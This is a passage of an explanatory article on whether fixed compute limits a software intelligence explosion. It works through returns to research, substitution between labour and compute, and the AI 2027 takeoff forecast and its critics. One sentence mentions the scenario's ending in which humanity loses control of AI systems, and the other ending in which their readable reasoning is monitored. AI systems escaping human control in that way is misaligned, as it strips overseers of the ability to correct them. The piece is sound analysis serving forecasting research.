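# Compute bottlenecks, the intelligence explosion and the AI 2027 forecast

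## How compute and research effort combine to improve AI

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over improving AI, and progress speeds up because each generation is better at it than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the current debate concerns a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Whether that can happen depends largely on computing power, or compute, because developers need chips to test research ideas and to train and run finished systems.

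### What developers use compute for

Training compute goes into the long calculation that produces a model for release. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, for example in small training runs that show whether a new model design or data mixture is worth adopting. Inference compute runs models that already exist, whether to answer customers' questions or to run AI agents that work on the developer's own research. Those agents occupy chips that could have run experiments.

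Final training runs take a small part of AI developers' compute budgets for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs for released models at 9.6% of that. They also found low shares at two much smaller Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest includes experiments, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed.

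Newer figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. How much of the latter amount paid for AI agents doing research is unknown, but spending on such agents is probably growing fast across the industry. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, though they could find no public figure for the share itself.

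### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A developer can build a better model by using more chips or better methods. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this efficiency over time.

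Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic efficiency by this measure therefore rose 700-fold. A developer who used ten times GPT-2's training compute in 2026 would have 10 × 700 = 7,000 times GPT-2's effective compute.

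The multiplication treats a gain in efficiency as equal to the same gain in chips. That holds only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, which some researchers dispute. The multiplication also leaves out improvements that show up as new abilities. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which made the model far more useful in conversation. No measure of training efficiency captures that change well. They count such a change as a doubling if it raises the cognitive output of AI systems as much as doubling efficiency would.

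### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems can do every part of AI research and the number of chips stays the same. The loop then runs as follows.

1. AI researchers find a better algorithm.
2. The developer uses it to run more copies of those AI researchers on the same chips, or to train more capable ones with the same training compute.
3. The larger or more capable workforce gets through more research each month.
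4. It finds the next improvement sooner than the old workforce would have, and the developer returns to step 2.

The AI workforce could be large from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

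Step 2 takes time. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that the fine-tuning that follows takes much less. Eth and Davidson expect this lag to delay an explosion but think it unlikely to prevent one, since a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

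Two other loops involve hardware. AI could design better chips, which manufacturers would need many months to bring into production, or AI and robots could build more chips, which takes years because it requires new factories. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first because it is entirely virtual and has the shortest lags. The supply of chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Holding chips fixed is a simplifying assumption that isolates what software could do alone.

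### Returns to research, and why 1 is the threshold

A closed loop does not guarantee acceleration, because researchers use up the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues argue directly against Good that his intelligence explosion "may not follow" if ideas get harder to find or if there is a bottleneck somewhere in the loop.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two possible outcomes with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes eighteen, the resulting four researchers need four and a half. Progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings last 2, 1.5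 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the last.

The parameter r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done up to that point) doubles once. If r stays constant, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r. Each doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.

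Let AI do all the research, and let research labour be the only input. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the time for a doubling, relative to the last, is the growth in work divided by the growth in workers:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 this ratio is 1, so efficiency doubles at a steady pace. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, while at r = 0.8 it takes about 19% longer. The table applies the formula with a first doubling of 30 days.

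| r | Days to 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Days to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Days to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 219 | 738 | 4,915 |
| 1.0 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 1.2 | 121 | 188 | 248 |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters much less over five doublings than over twenty. Five doublings take four months with r above 1 and seven months with r below it, while twenty take eight months and more than thirteen years, respectively. An r somewhat below 1 therefore still allows a burst of fast progress if the first doubling is quick enough. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate a gain of roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year, which they compare, very loosely, to the present yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

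The value of r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the software loop could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion, before reaching that limit. If they are even roughly right, the limit would not stop an explosion until software had improved enormously.

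Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in human research effort. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson report a median estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson and colleagues cite a broader estimate for AI software of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and think it about 50% likely that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Both ranges include values above and below 1. The vision estimate measures the efficiency of training models, but the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the efficiency of running them. The formula applies directly only if the two efficiencies improve at similar rates, or if better models make up for having fewer copies.

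### The compute objection

All of these historical estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas for better algorithms. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the stock of chips stays fixed, they have twice as many ideas to test with the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further improvement may take more or larger experiments. Step 3 of the loop then weakens because doubling the workforce less than doubles the research completed, and an r estimated while the number of chips was growing overstates what labour can do alone.

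Eth and Davidson accept part of this. Their best guess from historical evidence is that r is about 1 to 4, but they lower it to about 0.5 to 2 when hardware stays fixed. They also caution that growing compute may have let researchers find the easy improvements at each new scale, and a fixed stock of chips would prevent them from reaching new scales. However, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

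The strength of the objection depends on whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes in research. In a restaurant that serves only roasts and has one oven, a second cook helps, but a tenth adds almost nothing because the oven is already full. Cooks and ovens are complements in this case, because more of one helps little without more of the other. To wash the dishes, the restaurant could hire a person or buy a machine. These are substitutes, because more of one makes up for less of the other.

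Most cases lie somewhere in between. Very good cooks could serve more people from one oven than poor cooks could, up to some limit, by keeping it full all day, spoiling fewer roasts and perhaps adding some cold dishes to the menu. In AI research, the oven is the compute used for experiments. AI researchers might catch a bug before an experiment starts, stop a failing run early, or move to work that takes little compute, such as prompting. Compute is a bottleneck if these savings run out early, so that more or better researchers add little. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The disagreement over a software explosion is largely about the value of this elasticity for compute and research effort.

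### Why the question matters for AI 2027

The dates in *AI 2027* depend on how compute and research effort combine. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, the United States and China race each other, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, exists by the end of that year. Humanity loses control of the systems in one of the two endings and survives in the other, where the developers keep the systems' reasoning in readable English and monitor it.

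That schedule leaves no time to build chip factories. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the slower path that sceptics expect, in which AI improves a little, helps to automate a little more of the economy, including chip production, and then improves a little more, over decades. A software-only explosion avoids that wait and takes about a year. Alexander grants that the compute objection is "directionally correct", but replies that intelligence can still speed up research somewhat on a fixed stock of chips, for instance because AIs doing the research can think faster. The AI 2027 team also asked human AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. The scenario treats such gains as multipliers on the speed of algorithmic progress, and these compound.

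Those answers are guesses about a situation nobody has worked in, and "somewhat faster" research is far from enough to reach superintelligence within a year unless the gains keep compounding. If the gains level off because there are too few chips for experiments, AI could take over the research in 2027, as the scenario describes, and still need much longer than a year to reach superintelligence.

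## How AI 2027 gets from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion paper to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they expect the gains to compound. They assume that AI can do all the coding in AI research by March 2027 and estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Their median estimate is about a year.

AI 2027 holds compute fixed from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. It assumes that no training run uses more compute than the one that produced the superhuman coder, and that the chips available for experiments stay the same. A compute bottleneck affects the forecast mainly by limiting how much AI can speed up research with the same chips.

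In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the forecast helped the team space out the story's milestones but otherwise served mainly to explain their reasoning. Making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the route into four milestones.

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers. People may still have to choose the experiments.
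- A **superhuman AI researcher** does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the company's median researcher, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher is worth five median ones, this system is worth 25 of the best.
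- **Superintelligence** has a lead of that kind over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each milestone, AI 2027 first estimates how long human researchers would need to get there from the previous one, using the same chips and no AI help. It calls this the human-only years. It then estimates the AI R&D progress multiplier, or how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it.

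The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so scarce compute lowers it. Diminishing returns instead increase the number of years that humans alone would need to make the same progress. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, human researchers would halve a training cost every year. With a multiplier of 100, it halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress plateaus.

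| Milestone | Multiplier | Median human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), after a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
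| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

Superintelligence comes four months earlier in AI 2027's story than in the median forecast. The authors kept adjusting the forecast after they had settled the story's dates.

### How 118 years of work fit into one

The three medians add up to 118 human-only years. To turn them into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from one milestone to the next. If a gap takes T human-only years and the multiplier rises from a to b along the way, the calendar time is

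T × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For the 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, the formula gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10, or 0.30 years. For the 95 years after that, it gives 0.16 years. Both results match the simulation's medians. The first gap takes 0.4 years by the formula and 0.3 in the simulation, which includes the 15% chance that there is no gap to cross. The simulation's medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, but its median for the whole route is 13 months, because any step can take far longer than its median but none can take less than zero time.

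Each gap requires about five times as much work as the one before, but the later gaps take less time because the average multiplier rises from about 10 in the first gap to 64 in the second and almost 600 in the third. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same work would take 24 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reach the 4 years by weighing four cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a researcher's job. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which would take no more compute than the old ones and which humans could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that the missing skills would take more compute to train, so researchers must first find algorithms that reduce the compute needed. In the remaining 30%, closing the gap requires a scientific advance, for example because research is much harder to grade than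 code. They allow about five years for each of the last two cases.

The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. AI 2027 assumes that about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, will have gone into AI by the time it matches the company's median researcher, and that humans would need 5 more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher. The total grows from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, to about 34 years (15 × 1.5²). Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 19. If the first gap took 10 years instead of 5, the formula would give 60.

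For the last gap, the one before superintelligence, AI 2027 assumes one and a half more jumps of the same size. The median inputs give about 80 years, and the simulation's median is 95. It describes the upper end of the range, a million years, as probably too high.

Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff. Four of them put the first gap at 0.55 years, and three put the second at one year if the superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027.

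### Why coding 100 times faster speeds up research only 5 times

The superhuman coder is fast, runs in many copies and is as good as the best human coder, so Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding goes about 100 times faster. But researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The company mostly gains better use of its chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland break this gain into five factors.

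**Flexible prioritisation (1.5x to 3x).** Companies divide their chips among many teams partly because a single team would leave them idle during the long periods it spends writing code. Today, a team with 20% of the chips might go only 1.5 times faster if it got all of them. With almost instant coding, it could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about 5 times faster. The company could therefore concentrate its chips on whatever mattered most at the time.

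**Smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x).** Teams would look for versions of their experiments that use less compute, and the company could put more effort into work that needs little compute, such as building complicated software around a model.

AI coders could reduce waste by checking every experiment for bugs beforehand and watching it as it runs, for a gain of 1.2x to 2x. Companies now commonly leave even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching.

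**Fancier experiments (1.1x to 1.5x).** One run could test more variables, or rule out more alternative explanations.

**Lack of diversity (0.8x to 1x).** The AI coders are copies of each other, so they share blind spots, which can only slow research down.

Together these give a speedup of 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x. AI 2027 rounds this down to 5x and calls the result a guess. The estimate leaves out any help the coder gives with choosing experiments, which would raise it. But the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman AI researcher, so it may overestimate the coder's speedup too.

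### How the superhuman AI researcher gets to 25

Once AI does all the research work, every part that depends on labour speeds up. AI 2027 estimates the resulting multiplier in three ways.

AI 2027's authors first extend the list of factors, including 2x to 8x for better choices from having so many researchers and 1.5x to 5x for better choices from having more able ones. Multiplying all the added factors by the coder's 5x gives 417x. They think this is too high and give it little weight.

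For their next estimate, they imagine that the company replaces every employee with a digital copy that works 30 times faster. The chips are no faster, so for each hour of work, a copy has a thirtieth as much compute as the employee had. The gain depends on how much this shortage of compute slows research.

AI 2027 draws on two informal polls about how compute affects research speed. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median fell in the upper part of the range from 1.2x to 2x. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18x. With a tenth of the compute, the Slack group's median estimate was 60% of their present speed, and individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because research at the leading companies needs more compute than the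 respondents' work does.

They then extend the 40% to a thirtyfold cut in compute, which they say leaves 22% of the speed. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so the copies make progress about 7 times faster. The 22% is a small error, because their published formula, 0.4 to the power of log₁₀ 30, gives 26%, which would make the speedup nearly 8x. The choice of 40% matters far more. With the poll's 60%, the same formula gives a speedup of 14x, and with the lowest answer, 20%, it gives about 3x.

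The formula also puts no ceiling on the speed of progress. If each tenfold cut in compute reduces progress to 40% of its previous speed, then making the workers ten times faster always makes progress four times faster, however fast they are. Under the hard limits that Epoch AI's researchers consider likely, these gains would level off. The authors themselves are reluctant to extrapolate the poll results much beyond 30x.

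AI 2027 starts from the 7x speedup to estimate the speedup from a full superhuman AI researcher. Having 30 times as many workers triples the speed, because the extra workers can watch experiments, think harder about their design and pursue theory that needs few chips. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies the speed by another 2.5. The copies' shared blind spots reduce it by between 5% and 75%. The result is a 26x speedup, with a 90% range of 8x to 139x.

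The last method uses an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The respondents imagined 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Their estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress ran from about 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because about half of overall progress comes from training compute, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiply by 2.5 because the survey asked about copies of ordinary staff rather than the best researcher, which gives 24x.

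AI 2027 settles on 25x and notes that the two survey-based methods agree surprisingly well. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5, so an error in it would affect both estimates. The survey of five also gives a reason to distrust estimates built by multiplying separate factors. When the respondents estimated the gains one by one, the products averaged 14x, almost three times their direct answers.

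### Research taste and the later multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that scarce chips and slow experiments would soon bring sharply diminishing returns if AI only did the same experiments better. They expect the multiplier to keep rising because of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and reading their results. A researcher who picks experiments ten times as informative learns ten times as much from the same chips.

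The size of the effect comes from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two hypothetical versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as the best employee and one where everyone is as good as the median employee. The authors had guessed that research would go 4 times faster in the better company. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x overall and 3.25x for taste alone. The 2.5x in the previous estimates is the square root of 6.25. This assumes that a real company, with its mixture of abilities, is halfway between the two hypothetical ones on a logarithmic scale.

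The superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best gaps above the best human. Each gap is 3.25x, so together they multiply to about 10x and raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, AI 2027 estimates a further gain of 10^1.25, or about 18x, but reduces it to 8x because returns diminish, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

These steps require taste to keep improving well beyond any human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement over the best humans, while the forecast needs only an 80-fold rise in the multiplier after the superhuman AI researcher. They argue that if the best people were close to a limit, differences between researchers would shrink near the top, which doesn't seem to happen. They guess that a population of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best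 researcher, and human minds are only a small part of all possible minds. They call this highly speculative. They agree that the multiplier must stop rising somewhere, but say the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000.

Differences between people are reasonable evidence that taste matters, but eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question cannot establish how much. Employees also identify their best colleagues by their successes, some of which may be due more to luck or a generous share of the chips than to taste. The survey also cannot show whether later improvements in taste would help as much as the first.

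### Returns to research of about 4

The same assumptions imply a value for r, the returns to research. Between the median AI researcher and the superhuman one, the total stock of research grows from 10 to 15 human-only years, or about 0.6 doublings. The authors expect the speed of progress to rise about 5-fold over the same gap, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. If the gap took 10 human-only years instead of 5, r would be 2.3.

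Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, and his later estimate is 1.2. Both are above 1, but a modest compute bottleneck would push the later one below 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the disagreement to how one counts new abilities. Davidson mainly measures efficiency "down", as how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model. One could also measure it "up", as how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new model. The second number could be far larger, or even infinite if the old algorithms could never match the new model. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not catch up with the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider too small an adjustment.

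AI 2027 is right that measuring down misses something, but nobody has a good way of measuring up, so the argument supports an r higher than Davidson's but doesn't show that it is 4. The comparison is also rough, because Davidson's estimate starts from measured efficiency gains, while AI 2027's comes from a guess about how many years humans would need and a survey about how much better the best researchers are.

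### The chips and AI copies available in 2027

The number of chips grows during the scenario. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's AI chips to reach the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027, ten times the number in March 2025. The leading company would use 15 to 20 million of them. The table gives his projections for that company, with experiment compute calculated from his figures.

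| 2027 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use (million H100-equivalents) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Share for experiments | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Experiment compute (million H100-equivalents) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Share for running AI researchers | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| AI copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Speed of each copy (tokens, or pieces of words, per second) | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
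| Average multiplier | 4 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |

Dean calls experiment compute an increasingly important bottleneck. He keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6% because a larger share would leave the company with too few chips to run the experiments its researchers could design. Even so, the copies of the AI researchers grow in number and speed, partly because better algorithms let a model with 2 trillion parameters do more than one with 10 trillion did at the start of the year.

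His summary puts the AI workforce at the end of 2027 at about a million copies thinking 50 times faster than humans, but his table lists 600,000 copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 200,000 copies, which they treat as equal to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times faster than the best human. These differences matter little if the main constraint is the supply of chips for experiments.

Experiment compute grows about fivefold during 2027 in Dean's projection, while Kokotajlo and Lifland hold it constant. Their forecast is cautious in this respect, and they say they did not have time to model compute growth. But more than half of Dean's increase comes from moving chips to experiments from other uses. He supposes that experiments took only 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024, against 40% for training runs, and describes this part of his work as a best guess. Denain and Wu's much lower figure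 for final training runs suggests that experiments may already have had a larger share, although Dean's figure also covers models that were never released. A larger starting share would leave the company fewer chips to move.

### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole process can go. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, research can go at most 10 times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

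Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law applies only if the work stays the same. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, the law limits the gain to 2x. But the gain can exceed 2x if AI also chooses much better experiments, because each one then brings more progress.

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) is the most detailed criticism on this point. Newman argues that the reply works for a process with two parts that multiply, but AI development also includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. In an example from the discussion under his post, AI barely speeds up ten of 200 activities. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can go at most 100 times faster. A multiplier of 2,000 requires AI to greatly speed up almost all of the work, which Newman calls "pricing to perfection".

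Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, because it did not hold for the milestones as AI 2027 defines them. Newman's *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher must by definition outdo humans at whatever task would otherwise hold research up. It also works 30 times faster, so even a task at which it is no better than a person takes a thirtieth of the time.

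However, the broad definitions make the milestones much harder to reach, because a system must have no weak spots in research, not just be excellent at most of it. Newman concluded that he might now expect the milestones to take longer, which would lengthen the human-only years. He also still doubted that such speedups were possible with roughly constant supplies of compute, human experts and data from outside the AI systems.

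Compute is the more serious of these doubts, since a faster researcher does not make an experiment run faster on the same chips. One commenter who rejected the Amdahl argument agreed that compute bottlenecks "could be very important", but thought that much better taste and flawless execution might make experiments over 100 times more useful. Another asked where such taste would come from, and suggested it could come from seeing many more experiments, learning more from each one, or thinking much longer before choosing. If AI has to see many more experiments first, improving its taste also requires compute.

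### Whether compute dominates progress

Some critics think that compute drives AI progress and that researchers matter much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland break this view into several claims: training compute matters far more than algorithms, experiment compute matters far more than the number and quality of researchers, new algorithms mostly adapt AI to larger scales, and algorithms will be close to their limits by the time AI does all the research.

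The AI 2027 team agrees that compute matters, but says that its multipliers already allow for it and that critics exaggerate how tight the bottleneck is. It cites the survey in which the best researchers made progress about six times faster than median ones with the same compute, and the very high pay that companies offer top researchers. AI models have also improved consistently with a fixed amount of compute, though partly because developers train small models on the output of large ones. The team thinks AI is unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence when it takes over research, given how much human ability varies and how inefficient the human brain is in some respects.

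The pay is good evidence that talent is valuable to companies whose supply of chips grows every year, but it doesn't show what talent would be worth if that supply stopped growing and the number of researchers rose 30-fold. The improvement at fixed cost has a similar weakness as evidence, because developers kept spending more compute on finding the better methods.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data. Even if r started above 1, they expect it would soon fall below, so a software explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their own estimate of r is higher and that r will probably stay well above 1. Their reply relies on the figure of about 4, and therefore on the guesses behind it.

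The forecast's date ranges do not reflect this disagreement. The simulation varies how many years each step would take human researchers alone, but uses a single value for each AI speedup, a limitation the authors acknowledge. The 80% range for superintelligence, from June 2027 to after 2100, therefore assumes that AI speeds up research by exactly 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold at the later milestones. In December 2025 the authors added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and pointed readers to a newer model.

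## How low a ceiling fixed compute would set: Epoch's objection and Davidson's reply

Under AI 2027's rule for scarce compute, ten times the research labour always makes progress about four times faster. Researchers at Epoch AI think instead that a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum speed, and that AI would soon reach it. Both positions fit the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, a formula economists use to combine two inputs, and they differ mainly in one number.

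### The formula and its ceiling

Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour and Y the speed of algorithmic progress. The CES function is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour at the starting point. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.7 means that when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 7% more machines per worker. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

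To find the maximum speed, set today's compute, labour and speed to 1, keep K at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.4 it falls from 1 to 0.40 with ten times the labour and to 0.06 with a thousand times. With unlimited labour the term vanishes, and the speed approaches

Y = α^(1/ρ)

For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so research could go at most 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there were. The table gives research speed as a multiple of today's, with α = 0.5.

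| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function, and the ceiling disappears. AI 2027's rule has this form, with α of about 0.4.

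Tom Davidson sets α to 0.5 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the most detailed reply to Epoch. In the comments on a forum copy of the post, he defends this value by arguing that neither input alone limits research today, since companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more chips. That is good evidence that more of either input would help, but not that both matter equally, and the ceiling is sensitive to α. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 98x if α is 0.4 and 13x if α is 0.6.

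The ceiling limits the speed of research, not how good software can eventually become. Once research reaches its maximum speed, software keeps improving, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last because ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

In early 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued for a low ceiling in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch had earlier estimated that a software explosion was about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments.

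They point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields Epoch has studied, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show how far extra labour could make up for a lack of compute.

They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one for US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. That corresponds to a ρ of −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4, and to a maximum speed of five or six times today's. They used this estimate to argue that a software explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold.

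In the 2021 version of their study, Oberfield and Raval estimate the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7, which lowers the ceiling to between 2x and 5x. But in the 2014 version, they also report substantially higher elasticities in less-developed countries. The elasticity evidently depends on how an economy makes things, and an AI company differs from an American factory even more than a foreign factory does.

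Erdil and Barnett add that software libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, have automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating research. They admit that this bears on whether one research task can replace another, rather than on whether labour can replace experiments. They call all this evidence low-quality and do not rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research. They conclude that a software explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

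### How soon acceleration would stop

Davidson wasn't sure where the claim of less than tenfold came from, since a speed limit alone does not imply it. One way to get there is to work out how the returns to research, r, change as labour grows. Suppose that experiment compute stays constant and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, as in the later simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

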